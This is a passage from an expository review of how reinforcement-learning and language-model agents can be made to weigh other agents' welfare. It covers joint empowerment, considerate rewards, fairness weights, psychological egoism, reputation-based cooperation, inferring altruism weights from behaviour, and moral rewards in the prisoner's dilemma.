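An obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues call *joint empowerment*. This protected bystanders better than they had expected. In the 106 variants where the original helper had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. (In an appendix, the proportions are reversed, with a rise in 51 variants and no significant difference in 55.) The increases averaged only about 2% over the level with a random helper.

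Across the 106 variants, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the original helper, and the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original hallway layout, both people still did better than with a random helper.

A simple example shows how the sum can make the user worse off. Suppose one action gives the user 2 bits of empowerment and the bystander 0.5, and another gives the user 1.5 and the bystander 2. The sum favours the second action by 3.5 to 2.5, so the user loses half a bit. If the bystander's empowerment has a weight of w, the second action is better when

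1.5 + 2w > 2 + 0.5w

which means w above 1/3. A designer who wanted to put the user first could choose a smaller weight. If there were also a third action that gave 2 bits to each, any positive weight would be enough to make the helper prefer it to the first.

In the hallway, moving aside seems to be such an action, but the joint helper earned the user less reward than the original helper. Equal weights may have led it to spend its time on the bystander, or the combined reward may have been harder to learn from. It would be useful to test smaller weights on the bystander's reward.

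*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later results support the claim about not harming the bystander, but show that the user may get less help. Whether that is a fault depends on what the helper is for. Yang and colleagues suggest that a helper which accepts a lower reward for the user to protect others may be better aligned with society's values. Ignoring a bystander can also be bad for the user. The researchers quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who researches assistive robots, as saying that a device won't be used regularly unless it makes the caregiver's life a lot easier.

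Joint empowerment is also limited in practice because the helper has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

### An agent that considers who comes next

Some agents have a task of their own, with everyone else as a bystander. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) give such an agent an extra reward that depends on the state in which it leaves the world. In their example, a robot shares a kitchen with university students and cooks there before others use it.

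On every step before the last, the robot receives α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is the reward for its own task. On the last step it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a *value function*, which gives the return that somebody can expect from a given state. The robot may not know who will come next or what they want, so it has a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The sum is then the expected future return of others. One V might stand for a student who wants a salad, and another for a student with a peanut allergy.

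The two α's are "caring coefficients". The robot is self-centred when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and selfless when α₁ = 0, since it then ignores its own reward. Between these extremes, the ratio α₂/α₁ works like an altruism weight on whoever comes later.

Alamdari and colleagues compared this reward with two others in four kitchen tasks. One covered only the robot's own task. The other, based on work by Krakovna and others, also covered future tasks, but on the assumption that the robot would do them itself. The first number in each cell is the number of extra steps the robot took, and the second is the change in the next cook's steps.

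| Reward covers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own task | 0, cook can't finish | 0, cook can't finish | 0, cook can't finish | 0, 0 |
| Future tasks, as if the robot did them | 1, 0 | 1, cook can't finish | 1, +1 | 1, −2 |
| Future tasks of the next cook | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, a self-centred robot leaves the fridge open and spoils the food, while the other two robots each take one step to close it. The peanut task shows why it matters whose future the robot considers. A robot that imagines itself as the next cook has no allergy, so it wipes the surfaces, which takes one step. The actual next cook is allergic and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. In the salt task, the robot is tall, so if it imagines itself coming back, it may put the salt on a shelf that the next cook has trouble reaching. In the cookies task,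 the robot actively helps by turning on an oven it doesn't need so that the next cook can start sooner.

In a preprint of the same work, Alamdari and colleagues also let two agents act at the same time, with the second following a fixed policy. Both need the only key to a factory. Each loses a point per step, and the second loses another 100 if it never gets the key. The table shows what the first agent learned to do as its weight on the second agent's reward increased.

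| Weight on second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so this is worthwhile if it gives the second agent's reward a weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. By letting the second agent go first, it loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so this is worthwhile only at a weight above 1 and leaves their combined reward unchanged.

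When the agents acted one after the other, a high weight did reduce the total. The first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second, which took more effort than it saved the second agent. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's advice to keep the altruism weight at or below 1. A very small weight produced most of the benefit to others, because the worst harms, such as walking off with the only key, took little effort to avoid.

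These experiments barely test how the method handles uncertainty, although that is part of its appeal. In most of them, the agent knows the next agent's value function exactly. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong list of value functions could lead the agent to neglect or harm others, and they say in the preprint that they haven't addressed how an agent would obtain a realistic list.

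Giving the extra reward only at the end can also create a reason for the agent never to finish. If those who come later can expect a return of −30, and the agent loses nothing by waiting, it can avoid the −30 by never finishing. The researchers prove that the agent will finish if every step has a negative reward, finishing is possible and there is no discounting.

### Who counts?

Both methods protect only those the designer has listed. Leaving someone off the list has the same effect as giving them a weight of 0, however much they stand to lose. The preprint of *Be Considerate* proposes a wide list that could include the climate and waterways as well as other agents. A weight can also be negative, which gives the agent a reason to hinder someone. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent might build a fence to stop a deer from eating the vegetables in a garden.

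Those on the list can still have conflicting goals. In another of their grids, three agents walk to an exit one after another, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, and the second agent loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The first agent gives itself and the third agent a weight of 1. If it gives the second agent a weight of 0, it walks through the garden, and if it gives a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

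The fence prevents a loss of 20 points, so building it is justified only if the altruism weight is at least 50/20 = 2.5, plus a little for the third agent's detour. Like any altruism weight, this threshold depends on the scale of the owner's reward, and Alamdari and colleagues say that suitable caring coefficients may be difficult to find.

A minority can lose out even if everyone has the same weight. In a third grid, an agent has to leave a key where five others might need it. Two of the five can enter the nearest room, four can enter a second room, and all five can use a common area that is further away. The agent's extra reward is its caring coefficient times the share of the others who can reach the key. At a coefficient of 1 it chose the nearest room, at 5 the second room, which still shut out the fifth agent, and at 25 the common area. Moving the key from the second room to the common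 area helps only the fifth agent and raises the share from 80% to 100%. Ignoring discounting, that justifies at most one extra step at a coefficient of 5 and at most five at 25.

### How should gains and losses add up?

A designer who wants to protect minorities can replace the average with the worst case, which *Be Considerate* also tries. The agent then receives the lowest value that any possible value function gives to the final state. In a test with a doll that six agents want to play with, the first agent left the doll near the majority when it used the average, but minimised the distance for whoever was furthest away when it used the worst case.

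A robot that plans for the worst case ignores how likely each possibility is. Suppose disinfecting the kitchen instead of wiping it takes one more step, and a cook with an allergy loses 100 points in a kitchen that has only been wiped. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, a robot that uses the average will disinfect only if the chance of an allergy is above 1%, while one that uses the worst case will disinfect even if the chance is one in a million. That may be right for allergies, but an agent that treats every remote possibility this way will do a lot of extra work for people who never turn up.

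In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues suggest two milder options: giving larger weights to those with lower expected returns, or letting a group's members vote on what the group values. To see how the weights work, suppose one action gives two people 3 and 0, and another gives them 1.4 each. The first has the higher plain sum, 3 to 2.8. If whoever has less gets a weight of 2/3 and the other gets 1/3, the second scores higher, 1.4 to 1.

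The same example applies to joint empowerment, since 3 bits for one person and 0 for another add up to more than 1.4 bits each. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) therefore combine people's power in a way averse to inequality and risk, while allowing for a wide variety of goals. Parts of the formula follow from properties they think such an objective should have, but a designer still has to accept those properties and set the remaining parameters. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they concluded only that an objective of this kind "might" be beneficial and safer than one based directly on utility.

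### Worse off than what?

Whether a helper has harmed someone also depends on the baseline. Suppose a bystander's empowerment is 2 bits without any helper, 1.4 bits with a helper that moves boxes at random, and 1.6 bits with a trained one. By Yang and colleagues' definition, the trained helper has not disempowered the bystander, because 1.6 is more than 1.4. But the bystander still has 0.4 bits less than with no helper at all.

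*Be Considerate* offers another baseline, the state in which the agent started. Each V(s′) is replaced by

min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the initial state. The agent loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by leaving them better off. If each V stands for a different person, a gain for one can't make up for a loss to another. With this reward, the first agent left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for the sixth agent. Suppose that moving the doll would save each of four agents 3 steps and cost the sixth 4. The average would favour moving it, with a net saving of 8 steps, but the capped version records only the loss of 4.

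This gives the sixth agent a veto only because the doll started nearby. It also gives the agent no reward for turning on the oven for the next cook, since that only makes someone better off. A baseline set at the start protects any advantages people already have, including unfair ones. If the bystander had trapped the user by blocking the hallway with its own boxes, a helper that cleared them away could lose reward for making the bystander worse off.

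## Can behaviour show whether an agent cares about others?

A common objection to the idea of an altruistic agent is that training by reward can only produce selfish ones. On this view, an agent that holds a door does so for the reward, as a waiter might smile for a tip.

The comparison between the helper and a tipped waiter relies on the word "reward". A waiter can spend a tip, but the helper can't spend the number it receives, and training would go the same way if the designer called that number a score. The objection would also make every human act selfish, because people always act on desires of their own, and the word "selfish" would then no longer distinguish some acts from others. Whether an act is selfish depends on whether the desire behind it is about oneself or about someone else.

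A more careful critic could accept this but object that the helper might still have a goal other than the recipient's welfare, and that its helpful behaviour can't rule this out. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether the same is true of people.

### The same dispute about people

*Psychological egoism* is the thesis that people are always ultimately motivated by what they take to be their own interest. *Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist holds that Pam was ultimately seeking some benefit for herself, whether or not she knew it. The thesis describes people's motives and doesn't imply that selfishness is good.

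Batson and Shaw (1991) take seriously the egoist's suspicion that even heroes act for their own benefit. Someone who gives up a place in a rescue craft may want to escape guilt and shame, or may hope for admiration or a reward in the next life. They may also have misjudged the danger. Batson and Shaw regard whether altruism exists as an empirical question, and C. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist, designed experiments to answer it.

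*Altruism: Myth or Reality?*, an article on the psychology site In-Mind, explains the logic of Batson's experiments. Experimenters show participants someone who is suffering and vary how easily the participants can leave without helping. Participants who only want to end their own discomfort can do so by leaving, so they should help less when leaving is easy, whereas leaving achieves nothing for those who want the suffering to end. In more than half a dozen experiments, participants who felt little empathic concern helped less when escape was easy. Participants who felt high concern did not show the same drop, which Batson took as evidence of altruism.

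May (2011) explains in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* that psychological egoism is false if the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which Batson draws from these results, is true. But a participant who leaves the room may still expect to feel guilty later, and Batson and Shaw include guilt in their list of selfish motives. Making it easy to escape the sight of suffering therefore rules out one selfish explanation but not others.

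The same design works on agents. Suppose a recipient is trapped for ten steps. A helper can free it at once for a penalty of 3 points, or leave the room and lose sight of it for a penalty of 1. The first helper loses 1 point for every step on which it *sees* the recipient trapped. The second loses 1 point for every step on which the recipient *is* trapped. If neither can leave, both do best by freeing the recipient, since they lose 3 points instead of 10. If they can leave, the first helper does so and loses 1 point. The second still frees the recipient, because leaving would lose it 11 points, 1 for walking out and 10 for the steps the recipient stays trapped.

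### What reward does to a policy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the egoists are right, the only way to get people to benefit others is to give them a selfish reason. John Stuart Mill, who was an egoist about motives and a utilitarian about morals, recommended social measures to make selfish people behave as utilitarians would. A designer who writes a reward function seems to do the same for an agent.

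But an incentive works on someone who foresees it and wants it, and reward doesn't have to work that way. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes this argument about a family of training methods called model-free policy gradients, which includes PPO and a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE. Suppose a helper holds the door with probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is a number that training can adjust. If z starts at 0, p is 0.5. When the helper holds the door and its return is G, REINFORCE adds α · G · (1 − p) to z, where α is a step size. With G = 1 and α = 0.4, z rises to 0.2 and p to about 0.55. The return has made holding the door more likely, and that is all it has done. The policy doesn't have to represent the return, predict it or aim at it.

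Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If it were trained to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner doesn't expect policy-gradient training to produce reward optimizers by default. His argument doesn't cover agents that predict their own reward and search for actions that maximise it, and those agents fit the egoist's account better.

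The difference between a reward shaping a policy and being the policy's aim is clearest once training has ended. *Two notions of a goal*, a later discussion of Turner's essay, notes that an agent whose training has stopped only chooses actions, while an agent that never stops learning, such as a person, learns and chooses actions at the same time. If the designer switched off the reward after training, a helper would keep holding the door.

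Turner's argument weakens the egoism objection, but also the case for calling the helper altruistic. If a policy need not aim at reward, it need not aim at the recipient's welfare either, even when the reward depends only on that welfare. Training on the grid with the door and the apple might produce a policy that pursues any of the four things in the table, and all four would lead the helper to the switch. Changes to the grid would make the helper's behaviour depend on which of the four it pursues.

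| What the policy pursues | Apple moved to the recipient's side | Switch moved to another cell | Button that gives reward but no meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on one particular cell | Goes to the cell | Goes to the old cell | Ignores it |
| An open door | Goes to the switch | Goes to the new switch | Ignores it |
| The recipient's meal | Stays away from the switch | Goes to the new switch | Ignores it |
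| Reward | Stays away from the switch | Goes to the new switch | Presses it |

The table assumes that the helper knows what has changed. A helper that has never come across the new switch may fail to use it out of ignorance, whatever its goal. Real policies may also fit none of the rows neatly, because training did not favour any one of the goals that led to the same actions.

### Selfish agents that cooperate

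An agent can also help others because they will treat it better if it does. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, trained 20 selfish agents on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation. Each episode had 20 rounds. After each round, either partner could leave, and the agents without partners were then paired at random. An agent knew nothing about a new partner's past.

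After five million episodes, cooperation had reached 75%. Most agents still defected in the first round with a new partner, but then stayed and, from the second round on, mostly cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat. Many also left any partner that defected after the first round. When the researchers removed the option to leave and paired agents at random, the population quickly learned to defect.

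Selfish agents behave this way because of the payoffs. An agent that defects against a cooperative partner gets 5 instead of 3. If the partner leaves, the agent then gets 1 instead of 3 in every round until it finds another cooperative partner. One such round cancels the gain, and a second leaves the agent worse off than if it had cooperated. By the end of training, the cooperators had mostly paired up with each other, so a defector was likely to meet other defectors. An observer who watched only the settled pairs might estimate a high altruism weight for agents whose true weight is 0, but would get a very different impression from an agent's first round with a stranger.

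Reputation can produce cooperation even between agents that never meet twice. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired 500 selfish Q-learners at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could see whether its own reputation and its partner's were good or bad. After each round, a *social norm* set each agent's new reputation based on what it had done and to whom. The table shows the reputation each norm gives for each kind of act, and how the population ended up.

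| Norm | Cooperate with good | Defect against good | Cooperate with bad | Defect against bad | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperates |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperates |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defects |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defects |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defects |

Only Stern Judging and Simple Standing, the two norms that approve of defecting against a bad partner, led to cooperation. Under Image Score, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known defector damages its own reputation. Under the two successful norms, agents learned to decide whether to cooperate based on their partner's reputation. Once enough agents did so, the rest of the population quickly followed. The number needed was lower under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

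Chiva Gil's paper is a three-page summary of preliminary results, and it reports that the likelihood of cooperation depended heavily on the details of the learning algorithm. But other work supports its main finding. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, also found that Stern Judging sustained cooperation among Q-learners. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a single agent trained only to maximise its own return learned to discriminate sharply by reputation when its opponents used Stern Judging or Simple Standing.

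*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a condition for this kind of cooperation to last. Suppose helping costs an agent c and gives the other agent b. If everyone can see reputations, eight cooperative strategies are stable under suitable norms when

γ > c/b

where γ is the discount factor. The reason is roughly that an agent that refuses to help saves c now but loses b in the next round, when others refuse to help it. If c is 1 and b is 3, an agent helps as long as it values the next round at more than a third of the present one. No term in the condition refers to the other agent's welfare.

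If others see the agent's reputation only with probability q, and otherwise treat it as good, the expected loss falls to q · b, so a selfish agent should help only if qγ > c/b. In the example, with γ at 0.9, it should stop helping once q drops below about 0.37. An agent with λ = 1 would help even at q = 0, because it counts the other's gain of 3 against its own loss of 1. Hiding reputations can therefore distinguish these two agents, which behave identically when reputations are always visible.

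### Identifying an altruism weight from behaviour

Villin and Dimitrakakis ask when an observer can work out an agent's altruism weight without knowing what anyone wants. They assume that each agent acts on the weighted sum, which for agent i in a group of n is

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

where s is the state, a stands for an agent's action, and the sum runs over the other members of the group. They call rᵢ the agent's *intrinsic reward*, meaning what it wants for itself. The observer sees only states and actions, and has to infer both rᵢ and λᵢ.

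Observing an agent in a single group does not separate its own tastes from its concern for others. Suppose a cook can either pass a tomato to a colleague or keep it. Let u be how much more the cook enjoys passing it than keeping it, apart from any benefit to the colleague. Let v be how much the colleague gains, and λ the weight the cook gives to that gain. The cook's overall preference for passing is u + λv. If v = 1 and the observer estimates the overall preference at 1, the cook may be selfish and like passing tomatoes (u = 1, λ = 0), or may be indifferent to passing them and care about the colleague (u = 0, λ = 1). The cook may even dislike passing them but care a great deal about the colleague (u = −1, λ = 2).

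If the cook's next colleague gains 3 from the tomato and the overall preference rises to 2, then u + λ = 1 and u + 3λ = 2, so u and λ must both be 0.5. A second colleague who also gained 1 would only have repeated the first equation, leaving u and λ undetermined.

The full problem is harder because the observer doesn't know what the colleagues gain, and actions affect later states. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents are in an equilibrium where each follows the exponential choice rule from goal inference, given how the others behave. Taking logarithms gives

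(1/β) log πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ r̄ₖ(s) + γ · E[Vᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s)

where β measures how consistently agents choose better actions, r̄ₖ(s) is what agent k receives on average in state s, Vᵢ is agent i's expected future return, and E averages over the possible next states s′. Behaviour reveals the left side, but everything on the right except γ has to be inferred. Even if the observer knows every λ, adding a potential-based reward to an agent's intrinsic reward changes the future returns in a way that leaves the behaviour the same.

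Observing the agent in two groups helps if its actions have different effects in each. For each action a, Tₐ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent takes that action in its first group, and T′ₐ is the corresponding matrix for its second group. Placing I − γTₐ and I − γT′ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor, and stacking the results for all actions gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The groups are sufficiently different if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which means that only a constant shift in the agent's expected returns could go unnoticed in both groups. If actions have the same effects in both groups, the right half of the matrix repeats the left, and the rank is at most |S|.

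The theorem concerns n + 1 agents who play in groups of n, with each agent observed in two groups. It states that the observer can identify every altruism weight exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if and only if every agent's two groups meet the rank condition. In a two-player game, observing three agents in all three possible pairs can be enough.

In the proof, an observer gets one agent's λ wrong and tries to explain the same behaviour by changing something else. Changing the agent's expected returns doesn't work, because the rank condition allows only a constant shift. Changing its intrinsic reward doesn't work either, because a correction that fits the agent's behaviour in one group doesn't fit it in the other. Doubling λ and halving everyone else's rewards also fails, because those rewards would no longer fit the others' own behaviour.

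The proof assumes that the partners' intrinsic rewards vary between states. If each partner's intrinsic reward is the same in every state, the agent's λ has no effect on what it does, so λ cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

### How well does the inference work?

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents, each with an altruism weight between −5 and 5, could form four different groups of three. The observer received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

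The paper's best method first estimates which policies could have produced the recordings, then looks for rewards and weights under which those policies are nearly optimal. Its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when it used several groups and 0.352 when it used one. Two earlier methods, which used only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

These errors are squared and rescaled, so they are hard to interpret. If random guessing means picking a weight anywhere between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6, and 0.352 to a typical miss of about 2.4. A miss of 0.6 is small enough to tell a generous agent from a spiteful one, but too large to reliably tell a selfish agent from one with a weight of 2/3, which is where mutual cooperation begins in the prisoner's dilemma.

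Another of their methods did well with a single group. Its error was 0.059, compared with 0.040 for several groups. The method assumes the agents are exactly in equilibrium, which was true of these recordings because the researchers generated them that way. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what behaviour alone can establish, because both methods also use assumptions about which rewards are likely. Those assumptions can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. When the researchers made them very weak, both methods struggled to recover the weights. The equilibrium method also took about 16 times as long as the best method and was less reliable in games with four players.

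The next test used a cooking game with three chefs, two of whom work on each shift. One chef wants to deliver soup, one wants to cook it, and one wants both. All three are slightly antisocial, with weights between −0.25 and 0. With recordings of all three pairs, the best method's error for altruism was 0.008, compared with 0.076 when it saw only one pair. The true weights were all close together, so this game tests the estimate of λ less severely than the random games did.

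The more useful result came from replacing one chef with an AI partner that acted on the inferred intrinsic rewards, with an altruism weight λ chosen by the researchers. When the estimates came from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. When they came from one of the earlier methods, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse. A designer can therefore set λ correctly and still build an unhelpful partner if the estimate of what people want wrongly includes some of their hostility.

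The method relies on a weighted sum with a fixed weight, which does not describe inequity-averse agents, for example. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Reciprocity need not mislead the observer if the recorded state includes each agent's last action, because the observer can then see that cooperation brings a selfish agent a higher return. If the recorded state leaves out a reputation that the agents can see, the observer may mistake reputation-seeking for altruism.

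### Seeing a need and responding to it

Another approach is to look at how information about the recipient affects the agent's choices. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents whose reward came from keeping their own energy near a healthy level, a process called *homeostasis*. In their simplest game, one agent has food and on each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that can't get any. The researchers compared an agent that could observe its partner's energy with one whose reward also depended on it. For the second agent, the quantity to reduce was

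D = D(self) + 0.5 · D(partner)

where D measures how far energy is from where it should be.

Agents that only observed the partner's need did not learn to help, but agents with the coupled reward did. Agents that had the coupled reward and also observed the partner's need helped more selectively, passing food more often when the partner was low on energy. The same pattern held on a small grid and in an open field. In the field, an agent that ran too low on energy couldn't move until its partner fed it. Even a selfish agent might therefore have benefited from keeping its partner healthy, yet the agents without coupling still didn't learn to help.

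In a further test, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned how its own energy produced its expressions and applied this to the partner. On the grid, the pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent only observed the partner, and for more than 2,600 when it also had the coupled reward.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison in a smaller model that he could take apart. His agent doesn't learn. It follows rules he wrote by hand, predicts what will happen to its own internal state, and picks the actions with the best predicted result. The partner can affect this prediction only through the agent's distress, which is

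d = d(self) + λ · d(partner)

In a one-step food-sharing task, the agent started with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. When the agent knew its partner's energy but had λ = 0, it ate the food and ended at 0.79, while its partner ended at 0.19. With λ at 0.95, it passed the food to its partner, and they ended at 0.54 and 0.44. The agent switched from eating the food to passing it at a λ of about 0.91. In a longer task, the coupled agent fetched food from one end of a corridor and carried it past a hazard to a partner at the other end, while the uncoupled agent ate the food itself.

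Sanyal then damaged the model in controlled ways, which he calls *lesions*. The agent stopped helping in both tasks when he switched off the coupling. It also stopped when he fed the coupling channel an incorrect value for the partner's energy, which shows that the agent needed accurate information about its partner and not just an extra input. A sham lesion, which left the channel working, changed nothing. The rest of the model stayed the same, so the agent must have stopped helping because of the change to the coupling.

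Coupling did not always lead to a rescue. When the agents used little energy, the agent in the corridor helped at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards. When they used more, it never helped, even at λ = 1. A failure to help is therefore weak evidence that an agent gives others no weight, since rescue may take too much energy or be too slow.

This is a small model by a single author, and its design guaranteed its main contrast. Sanyal acknowledges that setting λ to 0 removes the only route by which the partner can influence the agent's choice, so observation alone could not have produced helping. He also argues that coupling isn't a disguised social reward, because the partner's distress enters the agent's internal state and not its objective. But the objective is computed from that internal state, so coupling has much the same effect as an altruism weight. He doesn't claim that the agent is empathic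 or altruistic.

Like the people Batson's experiments were designed to identify, his agent helps in order to reduce its own distress. It cannot look away from its partner. If it had an action that cut off the signal and carried a smaller penalty than passing the food, its planner would select that action.

### Tests for altruism

These results justify several tests that each rule out a different explanation of helpful behaviour. One is to change or remove the partner. If the helper still holds the door when nobody is there, it has learned about the switch, not the recipient. If it helps only partners who can return the favour, or cooperates with familiar partners and defects against strangers as Russell and colleagues' agents did, reciprocity is a better explanation than a fixed altruism weight. Estimating a weight also requires partners that differ in what they want or how they act.

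Varying how much reward the agent gives up by helping rules out that it helps only because it loses nothing by doing so. Suppose the helper can fetch a berry instead of holding the door, and the experimenter gradually raises the berry's value. If the helper stops holding the door once the berry is worth 0.6 to it, and the recipient's apple is worth 1, its choices fit an altruism weight of 0.6. They fit equally well with a selfish agent that receives a reward of 0.6 for standing on the switch. Removing the recipient would distinguish the two, so the tests work better together.

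Hiding the helper's actions from others tests whether it helps for its reputation. Letting the helper avoid seeing the recipient tests whether it helps only to remove an unpleasant signal. Both tests require the agent to have some experience of the new situation. A Q-learner that has never acted unobserved has no useful value estimates for that case, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of its goals.

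To test whether the helper pursues reward itself, an experimenter can offer it a choice between reward without a meal for the recipient and a meal without reward. Choosing the meal is evidence that the helper is not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Switching the reward off is less informative. If training has ended, the policy will behave as before. If training continues and helping lowers the agent's total reward, the helping will probably fade. That would show that training can replace a policy, but not that the old policy was selfish.

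Inspecting the mechanism can show whether accurate information about the recipient causes an agent to help. Sanyal knew which channel to cut because he had built it. In a trained neural network, researchers would first have to find where the policy represents the recipient's condition. They would also need the same controls, a sham lesion and a scrambled signal, to be sure that the damage hadn't disrupted the policy as a whole.

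A helper could pass all these tests without caring about the recipient for the recipient's own sake. It might pursue the recipient's meal as a goal in itself, or as a step towards something else that has accompanied the meal in every test. An experimenter can tell these two possibilities apart only after thinking of what the something else might be, as Batson had to think of guilt before he could test for it. Even complete access to the mechanism may not answer the question. Sanyal's model adds the partner's distress to the agent's own before the planner compares any actions, and nothing in the equations determines whether reducing the total is concern for the partner or for the agent itself.

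## Do the findings hold for agents built on language models?

An agent in a gridworld starts out moving at random, so anything it does for others after training comes from its reward and its environment. In an agent built on a language model, reinforcement learning modifies behaviour the model has already learned. Developers first train the model to predict human text, which is full of people helping, flattering and cheating one another, and then train it to follow instructions.

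The starting point keeps its influence because developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from it. If we treat each answer as a single step, training maximises

average reward − k · KL(new policy, original policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies' probabilities differ, and k is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/k) and rescales. Suppose a model originally cooperates with probability 0.3, and cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. With k at 0.5, the best policy cooperates with probability 0.76. With k at 2, the figure is only 0.41, so the model still defects more often than not although the reward favours cooperation.

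When an agent built on a language model helps others, we can't assume it learned to do so from a reward for helping. But it can read a description of a game it has never played, so it might apply what it learned in one game to another.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave explicit moral rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-source language model with about two billion parameters, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the other player got 0. The researchers showed the model these payoffs and both players' previous moves, labelled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2", and asked which action would bring the highest score.

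The researchers based their moral rewards on two schools of ethics. Deontological ethics judges acts by rules, so the first reward took 3 points from the model whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. Utilitarian ethics judges acts by everyone's welfare, so the second reward was the sum of both players' points. The table shows how much more reward the model gets for cooperating than for defecting. These differences don't depend on what the partner does in the current round.

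| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | −1 |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
| Own points and deontological | +2 | −1 |

The utilitarian reward is the weighted sum with an altruism weight of 1. The deontological reward has no term for the partner's points, so its altruism weight is 0. It is altruistic only in the loose sense that obeying the rule tends to benefit the partner.

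After 1,000 training episodes against a tit-for-tat partner, the model behaved much as predicted in the table. It defected when it was rewarded for its own points. The deontological reward almost entirely stopped it from defecting against cooperators, and the utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time but still avoided breaking the rule. Some models were rewarded for their own points in the first half of training and given a moral reward in the second. They defected less after the switch, and in later tests they played much like models trained on the moral reward alone.

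The result with the selfish reward suggests that the model learned only from the current round. Always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, so a far-sighted selfish player would cooperate. The moral rewards therefore didn't have to overcome a far-sighted selfish strategy.

Tennant and colleagues also tested the models on four other two-player games, with partners that moved at random. They relabelled cooperation as "action3" and defection as "action4". The models trained on the deontological reward still almost never defected against a cooperator. Those trained on the utilitarian reward nearly always cooperated, even in a game where a model that had learned to maximise the total would have defected.

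Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned which labels to choose. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models could not adjust. When the same labels appeared in unrelated prompts without payoffs, the models tended to choose as they had in the game. This resembles the helper that learned to stand on the switch whether or not the recipient needed the door. The new labels don't rule out such a habit, because cooperation was still the lower-numbered action. A fixed preference for one label can't explain why the deontological models responded to their partner's last move, but copying that move would have been enough to follow the rule in every game. Training on many games with shuffled labels would better test whether a model can learn the principle.

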